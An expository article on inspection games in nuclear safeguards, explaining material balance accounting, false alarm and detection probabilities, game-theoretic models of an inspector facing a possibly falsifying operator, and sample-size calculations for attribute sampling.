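# Inspection games for data verification: how an inspector tests the records of an operator who may falsify them

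## What the inspector checks and how the operator could cheat

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a conflict between an inspector, who checks whether an operator follows a rule, and the operator, who may gain by breaking the rule and hiding the violation. The rule may come from an arms control treaty, a tax code, an environmental permit or a bus company's fare table. According to *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020), the inspector typically has the resources for only a partial check, and the operator plans any violation by taking the inspector's methods into account. Analysts use the model to work out how the inspector should use these limited resources and how much protection the inspections provide.

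In one branch of inspection games, an operator reports a list of quantities, and an inspector re-measures a few of them to decide whether to believe the whole list. Most of the theory, along with its vocabulary, comes from nuclear safeguards, the system by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons.

### Who measures what

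The operator of a safeguarded plant does nearly all the measuring. Plant staff weigh and analyse whatever enters, leaves or stays in the plant, and a national or regional authority passes their figures to the IAEA. The inspector measures a random sample of the reported items with independent instruments. If the results agree with the operator's figures within measurement error, the inspector accepts all the operator's figures and uses them alone to calculate the material balance, which is the plant's account for the period. *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980) traces this arrangement to the IAEA's model agreement of 1971 and works through the example of a German plant that made fuel from highly enriched uranium.

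Inspectors check individual items, each a separately recorded container or batch, and group similar items into strata. In the IAEA safeguards glossary, a stratum is a group of items with similar physical and chemical composition whose reported values are based on the same accounting method, so one sampling plan can cover them all.

The balance itself is simple bookkeeping. The opening stock plus receipts minus shipments gives the book inventory, the amount that ought to be in the plant. The amount that the operator actually measures at the end is the physical inventory. The difference between them is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

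MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

With perfect measurements and no losses, an honest operator would have a MUF of zero. Plants that handle only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, should report zero, and any other figure calls for an investigation. Plants that process powders and solutions almost never report zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has a small error.

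How far off depends on the kind of error. Random error changes from one measurement to the next, so overshoots and undershoots partly cancel over a long list. Systematic error stays the same for all measurements made with one method: a badly calibrated scale reads every drum heavy by the same amount. For a stratum of N items with random error variance σ_r² and systematic error variance σ_s², Avenhaus and colleagues give the variance of the total as

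N·σ_r² + N²·σ_s²

Suppose a stratum has 100 drums, and the standard deviation per drum is 100 grams for the random error and 50 grams for the systematic error. Over the whole stratum, the random errors add up to a standard deviation of 1 kg (the square root of 100, times 100 grams). The systematic error adds up to 5 kg (100 times 50 grams) because it is the same for every drum. Weighing the drums again with the same scale would reduce the random part but not the systematic part.

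The IAEA publishes the uncertainty it expects when a plant of a given type closes its balance. The standard deviation is 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 1% for plutonium reprocessing and 25% for separate waste storage. For a reprocessing plant that handles 400 kg of plutonium in a period, the standard deviation is 4 kg.

Whether 4 kg matters depends on what somebody could do with it. The IAEA judges this by the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material for which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The current values are 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. In inspection games, analysts assume the operator wants to hide a total amount M, called the goal quantity. In nuclear work, M is usually one significant quantity.

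That choice is partly a convention. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to reading the figure as the minimum needed for a bomb, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. He adds that if the IAEA halved its own value, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which makes any change politically charged in an agency short of money. Every detection probability in this field applies to a particular M, and it can be much lower if the operator aims for a smaller amount.

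### Two ways to take material

An operator who wants to remove material can keep honest records and hope that the loss passes for measurement error. The IAEA calls this diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). The inspector's sample will show nothing wrong, since every container holds what the list says. The only trace is a larger MUF than there should be.

The operator can instead remove material and falsify the records by continuing to report the old contents. The balance then closes, so the loss does not show up in the MUF. The inspector can detect the loss only by measuring a container that holds less than reported. This is called diversion into D, after the D statistic, which adds up the differences found in the sample and scales them to the whole inventory. Overstating shipments and understating receipts are falsifications of the same kind.

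The table shows both routes, and a mixture of the two, for a plant with an opening inventory of 50 kg of plutonium, receipts of 400 kg and shipments of 390 kg. The book inventory is therefore 60 kg. The operator takes 8 kg in every row except the first. For now, we assume that all measurements are exact.

| Operator's conduct | True closing stock | Reported closing stock | MUF | Total shortfall in the containers against the records |
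|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 60 kg | 60 kg | 0 | 0 |
| Diversion into MUF | 52 kg | 52 kg | 8 kg | 0 |
| Diversion into D | 52 kg | 60 kg | 0 | 8 kg |
| Mixture | 52 kg | 57 kg | 3 kg | 5 kg |

The inspector therefore needs two tests, one that compares the sampled items with their records and one that checks whether the MUF is too large. An operator who splits the diversion can keep both discrepancies small. A subtler method uses discards and transfers to waste, which enter the balance as decreases. If no inspector verifies them, the operator can use them to bring the MUF to whatever value looks natural.

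Poor measurement helps the operator cheat by either route, and the inspector relies on the operator for much of what it knows about measurement quality. For the German plant, Avenhaus and colleagues got the measurement accuracies from the company's staff and warned that some had not been confirmed by experiment. An operator who overstated its own errors could divert more material without being detected. The IAEA tries to guard against this by independently estimating the accuracy of the operator's measurement system and comparing it with international target values.

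### False alarms and missed diversions

Honest plants also report a nonzero MUF, so the inspector must set a threshold and raise an alarm only when the MUF exceeds it. The inspector may then wrongly accuse an honest operator, with false alarm probability α, or clear a cheating one, with non-detection probability β. The detection probability is 1−β.

In the reprocessing plant example, the MUF has a standard deviation σ of 4 kg, and we assume that the errors follow a normal distribution. If the inspector will tolerate a false alarm in 5% of honest periods, the threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 6.6 kg. If the operator diverts 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, into MUF, the observed MUF scatters around 8 kg and exceeds the threshold with a probability of about 64%. The inspector therefore misses the diversion roughly one time in three.

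Avenhaus and Zamir (1994), in *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy*, write the general relation as

1−β = Φ(M/σ − U(1−α))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and U its inverse. Only the ratio of M to σ counts, together with the false alarm rate. If the inspector wants fewer false alarms and sets α at 1%, a value the IAEA's glossary gives as typical, the threshold rises to 9.3 kg and the detection probability falls to 37%. If α stays at 5% but the operator wants only the 4 kg of the American yardstick, detection falls to 26%. Detection with 95% probability at a 5% false alarm rate would take a diversion of about 13 kg. The inspector can trade one mistake for the other by moving the threshold, but only better measurement or more data reduces both.

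### An opponent who chooses the defects

The formulas so far are much the same as those a factory engineer uses to test light bulbs, but the defects arise differently. A worn machine produces bad bulbs regardless of how anyone will test them, and the engineer can estimate the fault rate from past production. Falsified records have no such rate, because the operator can adapt the falsification to the inspection. If the inspector's portable instrument cannot detect a shortfall below 100 grams, a competent cheat will take 90 grams from each drum. If inspectors tend to start near the door, the cheat will put the short drums at the back. A long run of clean inspections is also weak evidence of honesty, since the operator may have learned how to evade the procedure.

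Inspection games overlap somewhat with quality control. Avenhaus and Krieger include a model from reliability engineering in which the analyst pessimistically treats a machine as if it would fail at the worst possible moment. In safeguards, an operator may deliberately choose the worst moment to cheat.

A statistical test needs a description of what cheating looks like, and here the operator decides that by choosing which records to falsify, how many, and by how much. The inspector's best test depends on the operator's plan, and the operator's best plan depends on the test. Game theory handles this mutual dependence with a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by deviating alone.

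Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, uses ticket checks on Munich's public transport as an example of an inspection game. If inspectors checked everybody, all passengers would pay and the checks would waste money, but if inspectors checked nobody, no passengers would pay and checking would become worthwhile. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium both sides randomise. Suppose, for illustration, that the fare is €3, the fine is €60 and a check costs €1.50 per passenger. The inspector then checks one passenger in 20, which makes the expected fine €3, equal to the fare, and leaves passengers indifferent between paying and dodging. Passengers dodge on one trip in 40, so the average check brings in €1.50 in fines, which equals its cost.

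Avenhaus reports that Munich's actual checking rate roughly fitted the formula, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. Part of the explanation given is that the checks were not truly random, because habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away in time.

When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, an equilibrium is called a saddle point. This case arises in data verification once the operator has decided to cheat and the inspector has fixed the false alarm rate, because the inspector then wants the highest detection probability and the operator wants the lowest. Suppose there are two storerooms and the inspector has time to check only one. The inspector's instruments would reveal a falsification in room A with probability 0.9 and in room B with probability 0.6. An inspector who always checks A catches nothing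 if the operator cheats in B. An inspector who checks A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6 has a 36% chance of detecting the falsification wherever it is (0.4 × 0.9 and 0.6 × 0.6 are both 0.36), even if the operator knows these probabilities. The operator can keep the inspector from doing better than 36% by cheating in A with probability 0.4 and in B otherwise. The inspector checks B more often because falsification is harder to detect there, which makes B the more attractive place to cheat.

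Officials have often complained that this kind of analysis assumes bad faith by states that have signed a treaty. Avenhaus answers that showing legal behaviour to be an equilibrium requires examining what a state would gain by breaking the rules. Examining this does not imply that any particular operator is cheating.

### From test bans to material balances

The study of inspection games began with the arms control debates of the Cold War. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) examined whether the risk of detection would deter a violator who did not fear consequences that outweighed the gain. Soon afterwards, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned game-theoretic studies of inspection.

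The first true inspection game in the open literature was probably the one in Dresher's *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), a paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. The paper starts from the possibility that a violator might tamper with the population from which the inspector draws the sample. The inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a production limit or seismic events under a nuclear test ban.

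Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, restates the model as a few inspections spread over a larger number of periods, with an operator who can count the inspections already made. In the smallest case, there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspector gains as much from catching a violation as it loses from missing one. The inspector should then inspect in the first period with a probability of only one third. It has reason to save the inspection because, once it is used, the operator can violate in the second period without being caught.

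Dresher's model assumes that the inspector makes no measurement errors. That assumption became hard to keep after the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, when the IAEA had to verify tonnes of material in working plants. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) dates a second phase of research from that year to about 1985, in which material accountancy became prominent and analysts had to include statistical decision theory in their games. Dresher did so too in *The Application of Game Theory to Nuclear Material Accounting* (Siri, Ruderman and Dresher, 1978), written under a contract from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which looked for the best alarm threshold for accounting data.

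The 1996 survey, whose authors also include Marc Kilgour, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir, belongs to a third phase, when new agreements on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons had raised new verification problems and safeguards had run into trouble in Iraq and North Korea. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) later set out a common framework for the field. It treats inspection as a statistical test in which one party can manipulate the data, and uses this framework to solve two models, one for material accountancy and one for data verification.

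## What each side gains and loses, and how the game splits in two

In the storeroom example, the operator had already decided to cheat and wanted only to escape detection. A full model must also account for whether the operator cheats at all, which depends on what each side could gain or lose. Avenhaus and Zamir built such a model for material accountancy, and the same structure fits data verification.

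### The moves and the payoffs

The operator moves first and chooses whether to cheat. An operator who cheats also chooses a falsification plan, which lists an amount for each record or accounting period. The amounts add up to the goal quantity M. With M = 8 kg and four drums, the plan could be 8 kg from one drum, 2 kg from each, or any other division. The operator may also pick a plan at random.

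The inspector does not see this choice, only data such as the MUF for each period or the differences between reported and re-measured values, all of which contain measurement error. Before the data arrive, the inspector chooses an alarm set, the set of observations that will trigger an alarm. With a single MUF figure, the alarm set might be everything above 6.6 kg. With two figures, it could be all pairs in which either figure is too large, or all pairs whose sum is too large, and these two sets catch different plans.

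Four outcomes are possible:

| | Operator is honest | Operator cheats |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | inspector 0, operator 0 | inspector −c, operator +d |
| Alarm | inspector −e, operator −f | inspector −a, operator −b |

All six letters are positive numbers, with 0 < f < b for the operator and 0 < e < a < c for the inspector. Both sides get zero if the operator is honest and there is no alarm. Avenhaus and Zamir also set c and d to 1 without losing generality, because payoffs have no natural unit and only their ratios matter.

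The operator's gain d must be positive, since an operator with nothing to gain would need no inspection. A false alarm harms an honest operator (f > 0) because it brings suspicion and an investigation. It does less harm than getting caught (f < b), because the investigation clears an honest operator and convicts a cheat. This reasoning relies on the assumption that every alarm leads to an investigation that finds the truth.

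Undetected cheating is the inspector's worst outcome, so c is the largest of its losses. Detected cheating is still a loss (a > 0) because, as Avenhaus explains, the inspector's highest priority is to deter violations. Munich's ticket inspectors, by contrast, collect a fine from every fare dodger they catch. Avenhaus and Zamir sometimes add the condition e < a, because a detected diversion means safeguards have failed, while a false alarm is only an inconvenience.

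The table omits the cost of inspecting. Avenhaus and Krieger justify this by noting that an agency such as the IAEA has a budget fixed by international agreement, so the amount of inspection is set before the game begins.

### Why a cheating operator cares only about detection

Suppose the inspector has chosen an alarm set. An honest operator triggers it with probability α and so expects a payoff of −fα. A cheating operator gains d with probability β and loses b with probability 1−β, which gives an expected payoff of

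dβ − b(1−β) = −b + (b + d)β

The falsification plan affects this expression only through β, and b + d is positive, so a higher β is better for a cheating operator whatever the values of b and d.

Suppose an operator can choose between two plans for falsifying its records, the first with β = 0.30 and the second with β = 0.45. A timid operator with d = 1 and b = 10 expects −6.7 from the first plan and −5.05 from the second. A reckless operator with d = 10 and b = 1 expects 2.3 and 3.95. The timid operator would do better to stay honest, but if it did cheat, it would choose the second plan, as the reckless operator would. The payoffs d and b therefore determine whether an operator cheats, but not which plan it chooses if it does.

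When the operator cheats, the inspector expects

−a(1−β) − cβ = −a − (c − a)β

Because c is greater than a, the inspector wants β as low as possible. With α fixed, the two sides have directly opposed interests in β, so analysts can treat this part of the conflict as a zero-sum game over the detection probability, even though the payoffs in the table do not add up to zero.

The argument requires that the operator cheats with some positive probability. Avenhaus and Zamir show that it does in every equilibrium of their game, in which neither side commits in advance. If the operator were certain to be honest, the inspector would never sound an alarm, and cheating would become safe. If the operator were certain to cheat, the inspector would always sound the alarm, and the operator would do better to be honest and lose f instead of b. This last step depends on f < b. In a variant where the operator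 loses the same amount from an alarm whether or not it has cheated, Avenhaus and Zamir find an extra equilibrium of "open conflict", in which the operator always cheats and the inspector sounds the alarm regardless of the data.

### The detection game and the compliance game

The problem now separates into two smaller games. In one, the detection game, α is given. The inspector chooses among tests with a false alarm probability of at most α, and the operator chooses among falsification plans that add up to M. The solution is a test and a plan. If the errors are normally distributed, for example, the best test compares a suitably weighted sum of the observations with a threshold.

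In the compliance game, the inspector chooses α and the operator chooses the probability of cheating. In equilibrium, the inspector sets α so that the operator is indifferent between cheating and honesty. This game is not zero-sum, because a false alarm hurts both sides.

Avenhaus and Zamir's numerical solutions show that the two sides' interests can overlap. In a two-period version with d = 1, they raised the operator's loss from an alarm from 0.8 to 6. The inspector's expected payoff rose from −0.73 to −0.42, and the operator's rose from −0.20 to −0.10. The operator cheated less often, so the inspector could sound far fewer false alarms.

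### The curve that joins the two games

For each α, the detection game has a solution, and β(α) is the probability of non-detection when both sides play optimally. The compliance game uses only this function from the detection game, so two plants with different drums and instruments but the same β(α) curve present the same problem in the compliance game.

When the operator diverts material into MUF in a single period, β(α) is 1 minus the detection probability from the earlier formula. The table shows values for the reprocessing plant, where σ is 4 kg.

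| False alarm probability α | β for a diversion of 8 kg | β for a diversion of 4 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 91% |
| 5% | 36% | 74% |
| 10% | 24% | 61% |
| 20% | 12% | 44% |
| 50% | 2% | 16% |

The curve starts at β = 1 when α = 0, because the inspector can rule out false alarms only by never sounding an alarm. It ends at β = 0 when α = 1, where the inspector always sounds one. In between, it falls steeply at first and then more gently. For the 8 kg diversion, raising α from 1% to 5% cuts β by 27 percentage points, while raising it from 10% to 20% cuts β by only 11.

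A curve of this shape is convex, meaning that it sags below any straight line drawn between two of its points. The reason is that the inspector can always toss a coin between two tests. Tossing between the 1% test and the 20% test gives an average false alarm probability of 10.5% and an average β of 38%. The best test at 10.5% cannot do worse than the coin toss, and here it does much better, with a β of 23%. By the same reasoning, the curve never rises above the straight line α + β = 1, which an inspector could reach by ignoring the data and sounding alarms at random. (Avenhaus prints the condition on the curvature with the opposite sign. That must be a slip, since it would put the curve above this line and contradict his own requirement that α + β be less than 1.)

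If the test is poorly chosen, β may not be convex in α. Avenhaus and Krieger give an example in which cheating raises the average reading by one unit and doubles its standard deviation from one unit to two. Convexity fails here if the test raises an alarm only for high readings. Once α exceeds 84%, that test flags honest operators more often than cheating ones. The best test also raises an alarm for very low readings, which cheating makes more likely too, and its β is convex in α.

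### Technical and political inputs

Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish technical parameters, such as detection probabilities and inspection costs, from political ones, which describe what each side gains and loses. They concede that in many applications analysts can estimate the political parameters only very roughly or not at all. An engineer can estimate a measurement error by repeating the measurement, but nobody can use that method to estimate how much a state values a hidden bomb's worth of plutonium or fears sanctions.

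Because the game splits in two, this ignorance affects only the compliance game. To design a sampling plan, an inspector needs to know the number of items, the measurement errors, the available effort, M and α, but not the operator's motives. At the chosen α, the solution also guarantees that the inspector will detect any falsification plan that adds up to M with a probability of at least 1 − β(α), whatever the operator's reason for choosing it. As with the storerooms, this guarantee holds even if the operator knows the inspector's strategy, as long as the operator doesn't know the outcome of any random draw.

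M is partly a convention, as the dispute over the significant quantity shows, and α properly belongs to the compliance game. Choosing α is a political judgement, which inspectors usually make without stating it by taking a conventional value such as 1% or 5%. Avenhaus and Krieger object that this habit comes from fields such as medical research, while in international safeguards a false alarm can have serious consequences for both sides. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet applied their own method for choosing α, because it depends on knowing the payoffs.

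The IAEA ran into this problem when it tried to compare states. Avenhaus and Krieger explain that a required detection probability can stand in for a single state's gains and losses, but no single figure can do so for several states with different incentives. Some administrators wanted one anyway, and the American statistician Carl Bennett remarked that they were looking for "a technical solution of a political problem".

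### Where the split breaks down

The derivation assumed that the operator wants exactly M. Avenhaus and Zamir treat any smaller amount as worthless to the operator and harmless to the inspector, and any larger amount as no better than M. Suppose instead that the gain is proportional to the amount taken, and that the inspector tests the reprocessing plant's MUF with α at 5%. If the penalty b equals the gain from 8 kg, the operator does best by taking about 3 kg, which the inspector detects only about one time in five. If the penalty is one fifth as large, the best amount is about 5 kg. The plan now depends on the size of the penalty, which is a political parameter, and the guarantee for 8 kg does not cover these smaller diversions. The inspector can ignore 3 kg if it is harmless, but three such periods would yield more than a significant quantity, so M should apply to the whole time over which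 an operator could accumulate material.

The split also assumes that b and d are the same for every plan, which is doubtful because an operator can blame many small discrepancies on a bad scale but would struggle to explain an empty drum. Suppose that d is 1, and that emptying drums gives β = 0.5 with a penalty of 2, while shaving a little off many drums gives β = 0.4 with a penalty of 0.5. The operator expects −0.5 from emptying drums and +0.1 from shaving them, so it prefers shaving, even though shaving is more likely to be detected. An error in this assumption does less damage than a wrong M, because the guaranteed detection probability still holds for every plan that adds up to M. However, the inspector may be guarding against a plan that no operator would choose.

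In the basic model, the inspector waits until the last balance closes, and the operator cannot change its plan partway through. Avenhaus and Zamir relax both assumptions in a game with two equally well measured periods. Delayed detection adds to the inspector's loss in proportion to the amount the operator takes in the first period, and the operator may abandon the diversion halfway. The table gives their results when the operator's loss from an alarm is twice its gain from successful cheating. The added loss from delay is expressed as a fraction of the inspector's loss from undetected cheating.

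| Price of delay | Share of M taken in the first period | Probability of cheating | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 50% | 61% | 8.0% | 61% |
| 0.2 | 44% | 60% | 8.5% | 61% |
| 0.6 | 32% | 59% | 10.6% | 60% |

As the penalty for delay rises, the inspector becomes more willing to sound an alarm after the first period, and the operator leaves more of the diversion until the second. The operator never uses its option to retreat, because the inspector sounds the alarm at exactly the MUF that would make the operator give up. At the highest penalty for delay, the share taken in the first period also depends on the operator's loss from an alarm, rising from 7% when that loss is low to 43% when it is high. The game therefore no longer strictly splits in two, since the falsification plan depends on both sides' payoffs. However, the error rates barely change, so in this example an inspector could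 still predict them fairly accurately with the simpler model.

Avenhaus and Krieger describe two ways to take time into account without political inputs. The inspector can count a detection as a success only if it comes within a critical time, such as the time needed to turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA puts this at seven days for plutonium metal and a year for low-enriched uranium. Alternatively, the stake can be the expected time until detection. Both approaches give a zero-sum game if inspections produce no false alarms. If false alarms are possible, an operator who delays cheating risks a false alarm at every inspection before starting, so the best time to start depends on how f compares with d.

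## Checking records one by one for large falsifications

The detection game is simplest when a falsification is so large that any check of the item would reveal it, as when the records list an empty drum as full. The inspector then needs no threshold, only a yes or no for each item, and statisticians call this method attribute sampling. Avenhaus and Canty (1996) point out in *Attributes Sampling* that its false alarm probability is zero, because an honest item always passes. The operator escapes only if the sample contains no falsified items. The probability of escape, β, therefore depends only on the number of items in the stratum (N), the number the operator falsifies (r) and the number the inspector checks (n).

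### The chance that a sample misses

Take a store of 200 drums, each with 2 kg of plutonium on record. An operator who wants 8 kg has to empty four of them. The inspector picks n drums at random, and there are C(N, n) possible samples, where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of N. A sample that misses the diversion comes entirely from the N − r honest drums, and there are C(N − r, n) of those. All samples are equally likely, so

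β = C(N − r, n) / C(N, n)

This is the hypergeometric formula. To get it into a form that is easier to compute, consider the falsified drums one at a time. The sample leaves out the first with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the n sampled drums lie among the other N − 1, so the sample leaves out the next falsified drum with probability 1 − n/(N − 1). Continuing through all r drums gives

β = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − r + 1))

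If the inspector checks 105 drums, β is 95/200 × 94/199 × 93/198 × 92/197, or 4.9%. With 104 drums it is 5.1%. To detect the diversion with at least 95% probability, the inspector therefore has to check 105 drums, more than half the store.

The product is awkward to solve for n. If r is small compared with N, the factors are nearly equal, and replacing them all with the first one gives

β ≈ (1 − n/N)^r, and therefore n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

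For the 200 drums, the formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)) = 105.4, which the inspector rounds up to 106, one more than the exact count.

The approximation can overstate β but never understate it, because every factor after the first is smaller than 1 − n/N. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) use this inequality in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* to show that a plan based on the formula meets its target.

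The approximation becomes poor when the falsified items are a large part of a small stock. In an example from Avenhaus and colleagues, three of five items are falsified and the inspector checks two. The formula gives β = 0.6³ = 0.216, but only one of the ten possible pairs consists of two honest items, so β is 0.1. The exact factors are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.33, whereas the formula uses 0.6 for all three. Even so, an inspector who used the formula to achieve a β of 0.1 would check only one extra item, three instead of two. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the exact calculation saves at most three items in all cases relevant to safeguards. They recommend the exact calculation where each sample is expensive.

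How the material is packed matters much more than the choice of formula. In the table, only the amount in each drum changes, while the 200 drums, the 8 kg and the 95% target stay the same.

| Plutonium per drum | Drums the operator must empty | Sample size by the formula | Exact sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kg | 1 | 190 | 190 |
| 4 kg | 2 | 156 | 155 |
| 2 kg | 4 | 106 | 105 |
| 0.4 kg | 20 | 28 | 27 |
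| 0.1 kg | 80 | 8 | 6 |

If one drum holds enough material for a bomb, the inspector has to check nearly all the drums. When the material is stored in small packages, the operator has to falsify many records to divert enough for a bomb, so a few checks will find a falsified record.

The sample also grows with the stock. For 2,000 drums of 2 kg each, the formula gives 1,055 checks, because the operator still needs to empty only four drums, and four are harder to find in a larger store. An opinion poll can use about the same number of respondents for a small country as for a large one, because it estimates a proportion rather than searching for a fixed number of bad items.

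### Dividing the effort among strata

A plant usually has several strata, and the operator may take material from any of them. Avenhaus and colleagues model how the inspector divides effort among the strata as a zero-sum game. Stratum i has N_i items, each containing an amount x_i of material, and checking one of its items takes ε_i minutes. The inspector decides how many items n_i to check in each stratum within a total time C, and the operator decides how many items r_i to empty in each so that the amounts taken add up to M. Avenhaus and colleagues calculate the non-detection probability as the product of the terms (1 − r_i/N_i)^n_i, which is accurate when the inspector checks only a small part of each stratum.

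If all items take equally long to check, the operator's strategy at the saddle point is to falsify the same share of items in every stratum. Every check then has the same chance of finding a falsification, so the inspector gains nothing by moving checks between strata. The inspector divides the sample in proportion to the amount of material in each stratum, so the operator can't do better by changing how much to take from each.

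In one of their examples, a plant has 2,000 small items of 5 g and 30 large ones of 1 kg, and the operator wants 5 kg. The whole stock is 40 kg, so the operator falsifies one item in eight, and each check misses with probability 7/8. It takes 22.4 checks to bring β down to 5%. The large items hold three quarters of the material, so they get three quarters of the checks. After rounding up, the inspector checks 17 of the 30 large items and only 6 of the 2,000 small ones.

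If checking times differ, the saddle point becomes

r_i = N_i(1 − e^(−κε_i)), with n_i proportional to x_i·N_i·e^(−κε_i)

The operator's diversions must add up to M, which determines the constant κ, and the non-detection probability β is e^(−κC). The operator falsifies a larger share of the items that are slow to check, so each minute of inspection lowers β by the same factor whichever items the inspector checks.

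For the German fuel plant, Avenhaus and colleagues calculated how long an inspector would need to verify the opening inventory with 95% detection probability. The inventory contained about 1,330 kg of uranium-235.

| Goal quantity of uranium-235 | Inspection time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 251 hours |
| 1 kg | 130 hours |
| 5 kg | 32 hours |
| 12.5 kg | 16 hours |

Below a few kilograms, halving the goal quantity roughly doubles the work. Under the plan for 5 kg, the inspector checks 48 of the 4,998 fuel plates and 200 of the 2,539 containers of intermediate products. The inspector also checks every cylinder of uranium hexafluoride and every piece of pure metal, because a few of these could make up the 5 kg.

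### What happens when the operator splits the diversion

The IAEA's technical manual on safeguards statistics uses a simpler rule. The inspector plans each stratum separately, as if the operator would take the whole of M from it. Emptying M/x_i items yields M, so the sample size is

n_i = N_i(1 − β^(x_i/M))

For the small and large items above, this gives 6 and 14 checks, compared with 6 and 17 at the saddle point. In the manual's example of a uranium plant with seven strata, the two methods give the same number of checks in five strata. They give 470 and 479 checks in the largest stratum, and 475 and 477 in the next largest.

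The overall detection probability is the same however the operator splits the diversion of M among strata. An operator who takes half of M from each of two strata falsifies fewer items in each, so neither stratum alone offers the required detection probability, but the operator has to escape detection in both. Taking an amount m from stratum i means emptying m/x_i items, and with the sample size above, the chance of escaping detection there is β^(m/M). The chance of escaping everywhere is the product of these terms. Since the amounts add up to M, the exponents add up to 1 and the product is β.

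This proof uses the approximate formula, but an exact calculation shows that splitting the diversion between stores can slightly help the operator. Suppose there are two stores like the one above, and the inspector checks 105 drums in each, the exact number for 95% detection in a single store. An operator who empties four drums in one store escapes detection with a probability of 4.92%, but one who empties two in each escapes with a probability of 5.03%, just over the 5% limit. Checking 106 drums per store, as the formula recommends, lowers the second probability to 4.82%. The extra drum is unnecessary when there is only one store, but it keeps detection above 95% when the operator splits the diversion between two.

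The manual also concludes that once M and β are fixed, the cost of inspection does not affect the sample sizes. If the inspector saved time by checking fewer of the items that are slow to measure, the operator could take all of M from that stratum with less than the required risk of detection. Costs matter only if the budget is fixed and the inspector wants the best β possible within it.

Avenhaus and colleagues add that the rule assumes every stratum is large enough for the operator to take M from it alone. It also treats all items in a stratum as the same size. In an alternative method, mass value sampling, the inspector picks random units of mass, such as single grams, and checks the items that contain them, so larger items are more likely to be checked. Avenhaus and colleagues object that this method has no satisfactory rule for choosing the unit and ignores differences in checking time.

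### Taking less than the instrument can see

So far the operator has emptied every falsified item, but if the inspector's instrument misses small shortfalls, it is better for the operator to take a little from many items. The IAEA's manual gives an example with 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium, and a goal quantity of 1,500 kg. An operator who empties items needs 75 of them, and the inspector can detect this with 95% probability by checking 470 items with a quick tester. If the tester misses any shortfall below 20%, however, the operator can take almost 4 kg from each of about 375 items, and the tester will miss this however many items the inspector checks. The inspector therefore needs a more accurate instrument as well, but because the operator has to falsify so many records, measuring 96 items with it is enough to bring the probability of detection back to 95%.

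Krieger and colleagues apply the same idea to a pond with 2,500 spent fuel assemblies, each with 96 fuel pins and 2 kg of plutonium. They consider three instruments. A simple viewing device takes an experienced inspector three seconds per assembly but detects only the removal of all the pins. A digital version takes about a minute and detects the removal of 30% or more. A tomograph takes seven minutes, including the time to lift the assembly into place, and detects a single missing pin.

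Suppose the inspector checks 10 assemblies with the simple device, 65 with the digital one and 25 with the tomograph. The table shows how well this plan works against an operator who takes the same number of pins from each falsified assembly until the removed pins contain 8 kg of plutonium in total.

| Pins taken from each assembly | Assemblies falsified | Checks that can reveal it | Detection probability |
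|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 25 | 98% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40% |
| 95 | 5 | 90 | 17% |
| 96 | 4 | 100 | 15% |

The operator does best by taking 28 pins from each assembly, the largest number whose removal the digital device cannot detect. Taking one more pin from each would triple the risk of detection. To have a 90% chance of detecting the falsification whatever the operator does, the inspector would have to check 172 assemblies with the simple device, 543 with the digital one and 379 with the tomograph. The measurements alone would take an experienced inspector about 53 hours, which Krieger and colleagues consider unrealistic.

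### Adding measurement error

Real instruments have no sharp limit between what they see and what they miss. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, set out how the IAEA takes this into account. An instrument has a relative standard deviation δ, and the inspector flags an item if the measured value is more than three standard deviations below the reported value x. The operator takes the same amount, M/r, from each of r items. Writing g = M/(r·x) for the share taken from each item, the probability that a check reveals the shortfall is

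P = 1 − Φ((3δ − g) / (δ(1 − g)))

The factor 1 − g appears because the error is proportional to what the item actually contains. Bevill and colleagues call P the identification probability. It applies only to falsified items that the inspector has selected. If the sample contains i falsified items, all of them pass with probability (1 − P)^i. Averaging this over the hypergeometric distribution of i gives β. The IAEA allows up to three measurement methods in a stratum and extends the average to cover all of them.

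The operator chooses r, so the IAEA calculates the detection probability for many values of r and reports the lowest. The earlier example of 200 drums of 2 kg shows how much this matters. The inspector makes 106 checks with an instrument whose standard deviation is 10%, and flags a drum if the reading is more than 600 g short.

| Drums falsified | Taken from each | Chance that a check reveals it | Detection probability |
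|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 kg | 100% | 95% |
| 8 | 1 kg | 100% | 99.8% |
| 14 | 571 g | 42% | 97% |
| 20 | 400 g | 11% | 69% |
| 40 | 200 g | 1.3% | 24% |
| 90 | 89 g | 0.4% | 16% |
| 200 | 40 g | 0.2% | 20% |

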